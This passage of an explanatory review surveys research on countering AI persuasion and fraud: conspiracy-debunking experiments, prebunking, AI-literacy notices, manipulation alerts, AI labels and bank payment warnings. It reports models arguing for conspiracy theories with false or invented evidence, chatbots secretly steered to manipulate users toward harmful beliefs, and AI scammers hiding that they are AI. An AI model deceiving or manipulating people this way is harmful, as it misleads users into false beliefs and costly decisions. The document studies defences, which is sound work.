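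The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it, a difference small enough to be chance. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracies just as readily and almost as effectively, raising belief by 11.9 points. It lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against them.

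Arguing against the theory was more effective than arguing for it only in producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against the theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. However, participants in the first two experiments found the AI that promoted the theory more informative and collaborative.

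After the conversation, the researchers told participants in the pro-conspiracy group that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief in the conspiracy by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below where it started.

These corrections had advantages that debunkers rarely have. They came within minutes, they addressed the exact claims the participant had just heard, and the first AI could not argue back. Participants also learned that the first AI had deceived them, and it is unclear from the experiment how much of the effect came from that news and how much from the rebuttals.

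In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only "accurate and truthful arguments" for its assigned side. The AI still lowered belief by 11.0 points but now raised it by only 4.6. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory as it set out accurate facts.

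The instruction did not remove the problem entirely, because an AI can mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts, leaving out the context and letting the reader draw the wrong conclusion. A fact-checker checking each claim separately will find little to correct.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the conspiracy, and belief fell by 14.0 points. AI companies can evidently build a model that is hard to use for promoting conspiracies, but this does not protect the public if a propagandist can switch to another company's model.

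### Whether people learn to spot falsehoods themselves

People would need fewer corrections over time if each conversation also taught them to judge the next claim. Rani and colleagues tested this with 67 people over a month. Participants judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that searched the web for evidence, and then judged new items on their own.

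Accuracy rose by 21% on average during the sessions with AI help. By the fourth week, participants' accuracy on new items without the AI had fallen by 15.3% compared with the start, mainly because they had become worse at recognising fakes. The researchers suspect that people came to depend on the AI's answers. But the study was small, and participants judged only four new items alone in each session. They may also have become bored, so the results are stronger evidence that the conversations failed to build a skill than that they damaged one.

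### Whether corrected people act differently

Correcting a belief about a politician does little to change support for the politician. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, showed people fact-checks of claims Trump made in his 2016 convention speech and in a general election debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what they thought of him. Coppock and colleagues likewise called the effects on attitudes "minuscule" in their experiments four years later. This can be rational, because a voter who likes a candidate's policies can accept that the candidate got a crime statistic wrong and still vote the same way.

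Public correction does not seem to make people post fewer misleading claims either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and compared them with similar accounts whose posts had notes that were never displayed. After a first correction, the number of posts changed by −0.1% (95% interval −2.7% to 2.6%), so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The number of misleading posts did not change significantly overall. The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material posted 10.2% more after the note, possibly because they felt attacked, though the data cannot show their motives.

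Yet notes clearly change some behaviour. Readers repost a post about half as often when it has a note, and the earlier study by Chuai and colleagues found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Reposting and deleting depend directly on the claim that the note corrects, whereas voting and posting habits depend on many other things.

Timing probably matters too. Rand told Hendrix that people in survey experiments rate true headlines as far more accurate than false ones but are about equally likely to share either, because they often don't think about accuracy when they share. Readers can see a note on a post while they decide whether to repost it, but they may not think of a fact-check from last week.

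A correction may change what people say in public without changing what they think. In the fourth experiment on AI that argued for and against conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. This gap persisted among participants whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued. Perhaps these participants did not want to look foolish to others.

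If so, the advantage would not carry over to fraud, because a bank transfer is private, and Doreen's caller had told her to keep it that way. The posts were also hypothetical. Unlike the petition experiments, though, this one compared belief and behaviour within the same person. The correlation between the change in a participant's belief and the change in what they would share was 0.41 when the AI argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against. A change in someone's belief therefore predicts a change in what they intend to do, but not reliably.

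### The dispute over how to measure success

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that research on AI debunking has defined persuasion too narrowly, as a short-term change in attitudes. They say persuasion also includes changes in behaviour and in how people look for information, which may take much longer to appear. They accept that randomised trials are essential for establishing cause and effect, but think trials alone cannot explain why a conversation works on one person and fails on another.

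Wardle and colleagues base much of their argument on the transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy experiments. Some participants dismissed the AI as naive about official sources, and others became angry. "I can't argue with a computer," one wrote. Wardle and colleagues warn that such conversations might strengthen the beliefs of people who resist persuasion, and that bad experiences could make people distrust AI more generally. They also point out that a paragraph of instructions produced hundreds of different conversations, so it is unclear exactly what the trials were testing.

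The experimenters have good answers to some of this. They followed up with participants after two months, which is longer than "short-term" suggests. *Just the Facts* varied the AI's instructions and found which element mattered. The average drop in belief includes the people who resisted, and the researchers estimated that belief fell in every subgroup they examined. Some participants' beliefs may still have hardened, but an angry transcript does not prove this, and a trial with a control group is the best way to find out how common it is.

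The evidence that debunking conversations change people's behaviour consists mostly of stated intentions and mock posts. To settle the question, researchers would have to record what people actually do afterwards, as the petition experiments did.

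## Warning people before and during persuasion

A warning about persuasion can reach people before they form a false belief, because it is about the persuader's methods or motives rather than a particular claim. Doreen could have learned months earlier that thieves ring grandparents and pretend to be relatives in trouble.

Defenders can warn people by teaching them about manipulation techniques in advance, which researchers call prebunking. They can also show a short notice that AI may try to persuade them, label a text as written by AI, or run software that raises an alert during the conversation.

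### Why a warning can raise resistance

People often take advice from a friendly stranger or a helpful chatbot at face value. Once they recognise that the speaker wants something from them, they can see the advice as an attempt to influence them and examine the evidence more closely. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out this idea in 1994 as the persuasion knowledge model.

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled earlier experiments and found that people also respond defensively to warnings. Warned people strengthen their own views and resist when the topic matters to them or once the persuader has started talking. On topics they care less about, a warning can backfire before the persuader has said anything, and people move towards the position they expect to hear. They may prefer agreeing early to feeling that someone persuaded them.

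Strengthening an existing view is useful in politics, where many people already have one. But before the phone rang, Doreen had no view about whether Callum was in jail. To help her, a warning would have had to make her wonder why the caller needed money by noon.

### Teaching the techniques in advance

Prebunking is modelled on vaccination, in that people who meet a weakened form of a manipulation technique should find it easier to resist the full form later. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues developed five short videos about common misinformation techniques. In the online game Bad News, players learn by playing someone who produces misinformation.

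Researchers disagree about whether this training makes people better judges or just more suspicious. Suppose someone sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true ones and four of the false ones. After training, she believes six of the true ones and two of the false ones. She now believes two fewer false headlines but also two fewer true ones, so she is no better at telling them apart.

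Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes two studies that found this kind of general scepticism after training but no improvement in telling true from false. Supporters of prebunking replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that games and videos both helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. The meta-analysis is the stronger evidence because it is much larger, although its experiments came from the supporters' own research.

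Much less is known about how long the benefit lasts. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, another meta-analysis, included 42 studies, and 35 of them measured the effect immediately.

Recognising a persuasion technique doesn't show that someone is lying, because honest people use the same techniques. A real hospital would also sound authoritative and urgent if it rang Doreen. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, therefore taught people about persuasion strategies and reminded them that a persuasive message is not necessarily false.

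The researchers built the lesson from 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. The researchers then ran an experiment with 749 American adults. Some took the lesson, which covered 13 groups of strategies and included practice on three claims. All participants rated the believability of 20 new claims, the false ones all written by AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

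The full lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The gain was 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics participants said were unfamiliar and 0.04 on familiar topics. Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, so the lesson did not make people cynical.

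A benefit on unfamiliar topics would be useful against fraud, because victims rarely know much about the investment or the lawyer in the fraudster's story. But the interval almost includes zero, and participants reported their familiarity after the lesson, so the lesson might have affected their answers.

The lesson had a much larger effect on an AI model. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate claims while playing American adults, and the lesson widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.77 to 2.06 points. When they taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 because its ratings of true claims fell. Lists of techniques may therefore be more useful in software that screens messages than in public lessons, as long as the software also accounts for honest persuasion.

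### A short notice about AI

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a four-sentence notice. Participants read that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can have motives besides giving accurate information, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

The two experiments had 3,208 participants, all Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The AI argued against the participant's starting position, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

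The effect looks smaller when measured in points. The warning reduced the change by an average of 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change without a warning. This differs from the figure of one half because the researchers calculated a percentage for each topic or style of argument before averaging, and because the averages give different weight to each experiment. Some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. The comparison between people with and without the warning is still fair, but "cut by half" is more precise than the data allow.

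The notice did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated change was −0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from −2.35 to 0.69, so a large loss of trust is unlikely. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether the notice would also weaken useful persuasion, such as the AI conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs.

Participants saw the notice just before the conversation. A chatbot company could copy this by putting a notice at the top of each chat, but users might stop noticing it after a few weeks, and the experiments did not test repeated exposure.

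These experiments also provide little evidence about behaviour. The main result of the first averages answers to four attitude questions and a choice about which of two charities should receive $100, so it does not show whether the warning changed that choice. The second measured only opinions.

### Alerts during the conversation

Software can also warn people as someone tries to manipulate them. In the *AI Watchdog* study, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot was scripted to manipulate them at ten points, for example by flattering them or claiming to have human memories. At one point it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

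Some participants had an animated dog beside the chat. When the software detected manipulation, the dog barked and showed a short question to make them think again. One group could dismiss the question, and another had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups read about the manipulation techniques beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. Each group had 30 people.

| Type of warning | Followed the steered advice | Flagged the manipulative messages |
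|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Lesson and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alert | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alert and written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the simple live alert had a statistically significant effect on whether people followed the advice. In the hotel choice, 50% of people without a warning chose the worse option, compared with 13% of those who got the simple alert. The effect of the lessons came close to significance, and the groups were too small to show reliably which type of warning was best. The alert that required a written reply had no detectable benefit, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the simple alert either, so the experiment does not show that requiring a reply makes an alert worse.

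Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted messages. The simple alert changed people's choices without making them flag more messages or report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. It may have prompted them to check the hotel's ratings without thinking about the chatbot's motives. Or they may have seen no point in flagging a message that the alert had just pointed out.

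For each person in the simple-alert group, the software missed about one of the ten scripted manipulations and raised about four alerts on other messages, so nearly a third of its alerts were probably false alarms. The compliance figures cover only the steered choices, so they cannot show whether the alerts also discouraged people from following good suggestions.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed alerts with 488 Americans. Participants chose a subject they wanted advice on, and the researchers secretly instructed a chatbot to steer them towards a harmful belief about it. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the chatbot might argue for risky decisions.

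After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might work on them and of the hidden motive behind it. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without any alerts.

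Agreement with the harmful belief rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the alerts and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People with the alerts also thought much less of the chatbot's ethics and intentions. Their rating of its ethics fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their intention to act on its advice fell by 0.52. Even with the alerts, 40.5% of users' messages showed no resistance, and only 4.6% confronted the chatbot about its motives.

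These alerts relied on information that a real defender would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use and which motive it would serve, and the alerts were based on that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics with an AI that saw only the text, but its answers barely agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction is therefore an estimate of what accurate alerts could achieve, and the study did not show how to produce them from an ordinary conversation.

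*AI Watchdog* did work from text alone, but its task was easier. The software had definitions of the five kinds of manipulation the chatbot used, and the researchers had told the chatbot to make some of them quite blatant.

It is also unclear how much DISARM's tags and explanations added, because participants saw them together with the general notice. The notice alone might have produced much of the effect.

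### Labels that say AI wrote the text

A label saying that AI wrote a message is simpler than any of these alerts, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require labels on some AI-generated content. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

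The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed its description of the author. Yet the AI label changed persuasion by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Older participants were an exception and responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. But a labelling law should be tested by comparing messages that carry an AI label with messages that carry no label, because human writers would not have to label their work.

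The wording may have weakened the test, because calling the AI an expert could have raised people's confidence in it and cancelled out any distrust. The data are also from 2024, and public opinion of AI may have changed since.

Earlier research on labelling the source of a message is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the source, especially compared with a human expert. In another, the label made little difference when the AI had tailored its messages to the reader's personality.

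### Naming the author and naming the intent

The notice tested by Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion, while the label tested by Gallegos and colleagues did not. A likely reason is that knowing who wrote an argument does not make the argument any worse. Three good reasons to pay student athletes are still good reasons when an AI has written them. But readers who learn that the writer wanted to change their minds have grounds to suspect that it left out the reasons on the other side.

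Authorship matters more when it affects the evidence itself. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flood is evidence because a camera recorded it, so a reader who learns that AI made the picture loses that evidence. Similarly, a reliable label on Callum's cloned voice would have exposed the fraud.

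Comparing the notice with the authorship label is not entirely fair, however, because one study used conversations and the other used written messages. The notice also mentioned mistakes and bias as well as the intention to persuade, so any of these could have made people more careful. A better test would randomly assign people to see a label about the author, a notice about intent, both or neither, in the same kind of conversation.

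There is also evidence that disclosing persuasive intent can fail. *AI Watchdog* describes a shopping experiment in which a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the influence of promoted products. In another experiment it reviews, people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. Smith and colleagues cite research in which disclosure made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

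Telling people more about the AI's intent may not help much either. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told some participants exactly which position the AI would argue for. This reduced attitude change by 3.50 points, compared with 3.23 for the general notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How fast fraud education fades

Banks and consumer groups warned people about fraud long before chatbots existed. In *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) tested a short lesson on investment scams in a trial that began in 2019 with 1,976 American adults. Participants watched a three-minute video, read the same information as text, or received no lesson. The lesson covered five techniques: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many others have invested, creating urgency, and giving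 small gifts to make the target feel obliged.

Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in several offers, on a scale from 1 to 10. For the fraudulent offers, the average rating was 5.41 without the lesson, 3.21 after the video and 3.03 after the text. Interest in a legitimate investment fell much less, from 5.14 to 4.80 after the video and 4.51 after the text, so the lesson mostly made people better at telling fraudulent offers from legitimate ones.

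Six months later, the benefit had gone. Average willingness to invest in fraudulent offers was 5.8 without the lesson, 5.7 after the video and 5.6 after the text, and the differences were not significant. People who had received a reminder after three months did better, at 5.2. Burke and colleagues estimate that the reminder group was only 9.5% less willing to invest than people with no lesson, whereas the original lesson had at first reduced willingness by about 40%.

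The trial does not show how quickly the first lesson wore off, because the researchers did not test anyone between the first day and the sixth month. Its effect might have lasted three days or three months. A bank would need to know how long it lasted to decide how often to remind its customers.

Almost all of the reminder's benefit also went to participants in the upper two-thirds for cognitive ability or financial literacy, so it did little for the people who may need it most. After six months, people in the bottom third for cognitive ability who had only read the text were less worried about the scams than similar people who had received no lesson. This did not happen with the video. All these results concern what people said they would do with imaginary money.

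Personal warnings have worked in more realistic tests. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes a 2003 trial by the AARP Foundation in which volunteers spoke by phone to 119 people whose names were on fraudsters' call lists. The volunteers warned some about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about television. When callers tried a fake sales pitch within five days, those who had been warned were less susceptible.

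In a larger trial in 2014, Scheibe and colleagues had volunteers phone 895 past fraud victims, then tested the victims with a mock scam two or four weeks later. A warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals than a warning about a different one, but only the same-scam warning seemed to lose its effect over time. Teaching people about one current scam may therefore give strong but brief protection.

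*Calling all fraud fighters* reports a trial that measured responses to real scams. Working with the US Postal Inspection Service, researchers sent tailored warnings to past victims of mail fraud and tracked responses to later mail scams for four months. The trial had 2,253 participants, and the warnings reduced repeat victimisation.

A mass message to bank customers was less successful. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord used its online banking site to warn clients over 40 about callers pretending to be from the police or other authorities. Jensen and colleagues compared fraud among clients above and below that age, before and after the message, and found no significant effect. Their data included only 247 fraud victims, so they could have missed a small benefit. Many clients may also never have read the message, and those who did would have had to remember it when a thief rang.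 A fraud expert at the bank also found it odd for a bank to tell customers not to trust people who say they are from a bank.

Fraud education might help even if it only makes people more suspicious. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), training did not make younger or older adults better at telling scam emails from real ones, but it made them more likely to call any email a scam. That would be bad for news readers, who would believe less of the truth, but it could help someone about to send £6,000, provided the suspicion leads them to phone a relative and not to ignore every message from the bank.

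### Scammers who hide that they are AI

Most of the AI warnings in these experiments appeared because the researchers controlled the chat window. A scammer will not put a notice above the conversation or label a cloned voice. Doreen could have read a notice about AI in her chatbot app every day and still not thought of it when she heard Callum crying.

People cannot be relied on to recognise that they are dealing with an AI. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, the participants who saw no label had all read an AI-written message, but only 31% thought an AI had written it, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. Asking the AI is unlikely to help, since the models in the romance-baiting study never disclosed that they were AI.

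An AI may also be more persuasive when people don't know it is an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study of 554 people by Ballot and colleagues in which an AI tried to reduce belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The AI had more effect on people who believed they were talking to a human. If labels become common on honest AI content, people might start to assume that anything without a label is human, although none of these studies tested that.

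Warnings about what a caller asks for avoid this problem. People who have learned to be suspicious of secrecy, urgency and requests for money can apply that lesson whether the caller is a person or a machine. AI scammers still use the old techniques covered in the investment-fraud lesson. But people still have to remember the warning during the call.

An alert on the victim's phone could supply the reminder without having to detect whether the caller was an AI. It would still have to detect the scam, which is hard before anyone has asked for money.

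Scammers also use forewarning when they coach their victims. A coached victim may see the bank's warning as the manipulation and resist it instead of the scam.

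## Asking payers to check before they confirm

Doreen had to go through several confirmation screens in her banking app before the money left. At each one, her bank could ask her to check something while she was looking at the payment, so she did not have to remember a lesson from months earlier. Because the screens only required her confirmation, she still decided whether to pay.

### The screens in a transfer

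Doreen first enters the payee's name, sort code and account number. Her bank can then ask the bank that holds that account whether the name matches. UK banks call this check Confirmation of Payee.

Next, the app can ask what the payment is for. If she picks "helping family", it can show a tailored warning about callers who pretend to be relatives. With a generic warning, everyone sees the same text, which may list several scams or just tell people to beware of fraud.

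The app can also ask who requested the payment and how. It might ask "Did someone phone you about this today?" or "Has anyone told you to keep it secret?", and Doreen's truthful answer to both would have been yes. The bank can use her answers to choose a warning or to decide whether to hold the payment. The last screen shows a summary and a button to pay, and may also have buttons to cancel, wait or ring the bank.

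The UK's Payment Systems Regulator expects a bank's warning to be specific to the transaction and to make clear that the recipient is probably a fraudster, according to *Scam prevention its about the journey and the destination*, a blog post from BioCatch, which sells fraud detection.

### The Nottingham experiment

Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) ran the largest trial of such screens in a mock banking app, reported in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*. They gave 8,958 UK adults three payments to consider: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent, and its emails or adverts contained clues such as a sender's address that didn't fit. Participants earned money for making legitimate payments and lost money for making the fraudulent one or cancelling a legitimate one.

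The researchers randomly assigned people to one of eight versions of the app, which combined three changes to a standard design:

- Targeting: the app asked extra questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when it judged the payment risky.
- Exit buttons: the app offered clear buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.
- Loss messages: the app told people how much they could lose if they went ahead.

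| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Legitimate payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 57% |
| Loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Exit buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Loss messages and exit buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Targeting | 23% | 65% |
| Targeting and loss messages | 22% | 67% |
| Targeting and exit buttons | 4% | 50% |
| All three | 6% | 49% |

Targeting combined with exit buttons did best. Compared with the standard app, it stopped 81% of the fraudulent payments and lost 12% of the legitimate ones. The loss messages alone stopped only 18% of the fraudulent payments but lost nearly as many legitimate ones (about 11%).

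Exit buttons without targeting mostly made people refuse more of both fraudulent and legitimate payments. d′ is a standard measure of how well people tell two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. From the percentages in the table, d′ is about 0.95 for the standard app, 1.1 with exit buttons and 1.75 with exit buttons and targeting. People became much better at telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones only when the app had both exit buttons and targeting.

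Targeting alone did not reduce fraud, which is surprising because the app showed people which payment to worry about. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people need a reminder that they can cancel and an easy way to do it. The buttons do not seem to have worked by slowing people down, since the time they spent did not differ significantly between versions.

Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021) gives preliminary results from the same experiment, based on 8,606 people, so its almost identical figures are not a second piece of evidence. The Open Banking Implementation Entity, which sets technical standards for UK payment apps and gets its money from the largest banks, commissioned and funded the work.

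### What a mock app leaves out

Participants read a description, looked at an email or advert and decided on their own, with no scammer talking to them. The researchers left out scams that could only work by phone or in person, so the trial included nothing like Doreen's call. In a real scam, the fraudster may also have coached the victim on how to answer the questions that the app uses for targeting.

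Participants were also unusually suspicious. They knew from the instructions that some payments might not be legitimate, and even with the standard app they refused 43% of the legitimate ones. The researchers think this suspicion exaggerates how many legitimate payments the new designs would stop. It could also exaggerate how much fraud they would prevent, because someone who already has doubts is more likely to press "cancel".

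The stakes were tiny. Each £1,000 in the experiment was worth £1 in real money, so the tax bill of £1,345.90 came to about £1.35. Nobody's earnings could fall below zero, so participants could not lose their own money.

The app also targeted payments more accurately than a bank could. It never misjudged a payment for some participants and raised some false alarms for others. The false alarms reduced legitimate payments by about 3 percentage points and made no significant difference to fraud. The researchers do not describe a version that missed the fraudulent payment, as a real bank's system sometimes would, so the 81% figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

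### Tailored warnings on real payments

*Mental States* (2022) describes a test on the Chinese payment platform Alipay that involved real money and real scammers. Over two months, the platform randomly showed one of three warnings to users whose payments its software had flagged as risky. About 4 million users saw the existing warning, which said "Beware of Fraud" and listed several common scams. Another 43,015 saw a message saying that the transaction was very likely a deception, that the other person might be using a fake identity and that the money would be hard to recover. A third group of 153,470 saw "You may be scammed", followed by details of a scam involving fake tasks and virtual goods, and advice to verify the order first.

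The fraud rate was 0.24 with the existing warning, 0.13 with the second and 0.17 with the third. The paper gives no units, but its significance tests fit only if these are percentages, so under the existing design a fraud followed about 24 in every 10,000 warnings. The second and third warnings cut that rate by 46% and 29%. The paper claims improvements of 62.3% and 45.8%, which do not follow from its rates.

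The new warnings also led more users to abandon safe payments. The share of safe payments that users continued with fell from 94.6% to 90.4% with the second design and 90.9% with the third. For every 10,000 warnings, the second design prevented about 11 frauds and led users to abandon about 420 safe payments, or nearly 40 for each fraud prevented. For the third design, the ratio was a little over 50 to one. Many of those users may have checked with the payee and paid later, so an abandoned payment was not necessarily a lost purchase.

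These results are more realistic than those from the mock app, but some of the improvement could come from novelty. Regular users may have seen the old warning many times, while the other two were new to them. That part of the improvement could disappear once people are used to the new design. Every group saw a warning, so the test cannot show how much the old one achieved compared with no warning.

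Starling, a UK bank, goes further by using AI to judge whether a customer's situation fits a known fraud pattern. The Paypers' *Starling Bank adds AI agent to detect romance and investment fraud* reports that an earlier version, which examined marketplace listings, led to a 300% increase in the rate at which customers cancelled suspicious payments. The rate therefore quadrupled, but that could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. The newer tool is opt-in, so it will not reach customers who see no reason to check.

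Generic advice can do harm if honest organisations' messages look like scams. In an online experiment in Kenya, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023, *Financial fraud in developing countries*) found that common tips for spotting scams made people over-cautious without helping them tell scams from genuine messages. This was partly because official messages often contained features that the tips treat as signs of a scam, so a bank that wants its customers to distrust urgent texts has to stop sending them.

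Two other trials could settle how much tailoring matters, but neither has posted results on its public registry page. One of them, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024), is an Irish trial by researchers from the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin. They planned to show 3,000 people a mock banking app with generic fraud tips, tips about the specific scam, a visual warning or none of these. With 750 people in each group, the trial could detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points. It would count legitimate and fraudulent payments separately, so it could show whether the tips improve people's judgement or only make them more cautious.

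In *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, Li and Meng (2023) planned a larger test with about 150,000 users of a live Chinese payment platform. It would compare a general reminder, a reminder tailored to the payment's purpose and recipient, a voice message, a 15-minute wait, and a block that users could lift by verifying some information. This design is more useful because it would compare warnings directly with stronger gates and count the fraud complaints that followed.

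### Why people stop noticing warnings

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they see it. A customer who sees a fraud warning on every payment learns that nothing bad happens when she taps "continue", and soon she taps it without reading. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises brain-imaging research in which responses to a warning weakened after only a few exposures. People are mostly unaware that they are habituating, and the effect can spread to other warnings that look similar, so a bank that overuses routine notices may make customers less responsive to its most serious warning.

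In the Nottingham experiment, the loss messages had no significant effect on fraud when the fraudulent payment came third. Exit buttons combined with targeting cut fraud from 27% to 5% when the fraudulent payment came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third. A button may stay effective longer than a message because people can use it without reading an argument. But the experiment covered only three payments in one sitting, so it doesn't establish whether the buttons would stay effective over years of online banking.

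Banks hope to limit habituation by warning people only about risky payments. A customer who sees two warnings a year is less likely to get used to them and has more reason to think the bank has noticed something. The consultants' evidence review for the Payment Systems Regulator suggests choosing payments by their value, their stated purpose and what the bank knows about the payee. Its claims about the benefits are cautious. It notes that researchers have demonstrated warning fatigue in other settings and says only that such fatigue "could also be present" in payments.

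In the Nottingham experiment, targeting most clearly benefited honest payers, who completed 8 percentage points more of their legitimate payments. It may also keep warnings effective over months, but that is still a guess. However, a customer whose scam payment looks routine to the bank will see no warning.

Banks could instead make each warning harder to ignore, but that does not guarantee that payers will think more carefully. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, an alert that required a written reply had no detectable benefit. Fan and colleagues showed 42 Chinese students a series of mock transfers, with and without a warning. With the warning, the students took an average of 2.4 seconds to decide instead of 1.7, but they did not refuse more payments.

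In a second experiment with 47 students, red warnings produced more refusals than blue ones, and commands produced more than gentler reminders. But none of the transfers was a scam, and their "risk" differed only by amount, so the experiment can't show which designs help people refuse the right payments.

### Victims who see the warning and pay

A warning can also fail when people read it. In November 2023, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) showed 1,035 internet users four payment scenarios, two genuine and two fraudulent, and asked how they would react. heise online's *Digital payment transactions* reports that 57% suspected fraud in the fraudulent scenarios, but only 24% rejected the request immediately. Of the people who fell for a scam, only 16% recognised it after a warning message. Many took the warning as confirmation that they were doing the right thing.

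The 16% comes from people responding to imagined scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often warnings save real victims. It also excludes people who had seen through the scam earlier, leaving those who were hardest to protect. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the 16% might have realised it was a scam without a warning. Even if the figure is taken at face value, warnings can still be useful. The 16% is close to the 18% of fraudulent payments that loss messages stopped in the Nottingham experiment, and a message on a screen costs almost nothing to show.

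*Mental States* reports interviews with real victims that help to explain why people pay anyway. About half of the victims had seen a warning from the payment platform, and about a third had skipped it. They said they had taken it for a general notice meant for other people, or for a fault in the platform. Around one in eight had asked the scammer why the warning had appeared. Judging by the percentages, the researchers probably interviewed only about 17 people, but the answers fit the case for tailored warnings. A victim who believes she is doing a paid online task will not recognise her situation in a general fraud warning, but she might in one about fake online tasks.

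Tailoring will not help much if the victim trusts the scammer more than the bank. Doreen could read an exact description of her situation and still think it applied to other grandmothers, because she had heard Callum's voice.
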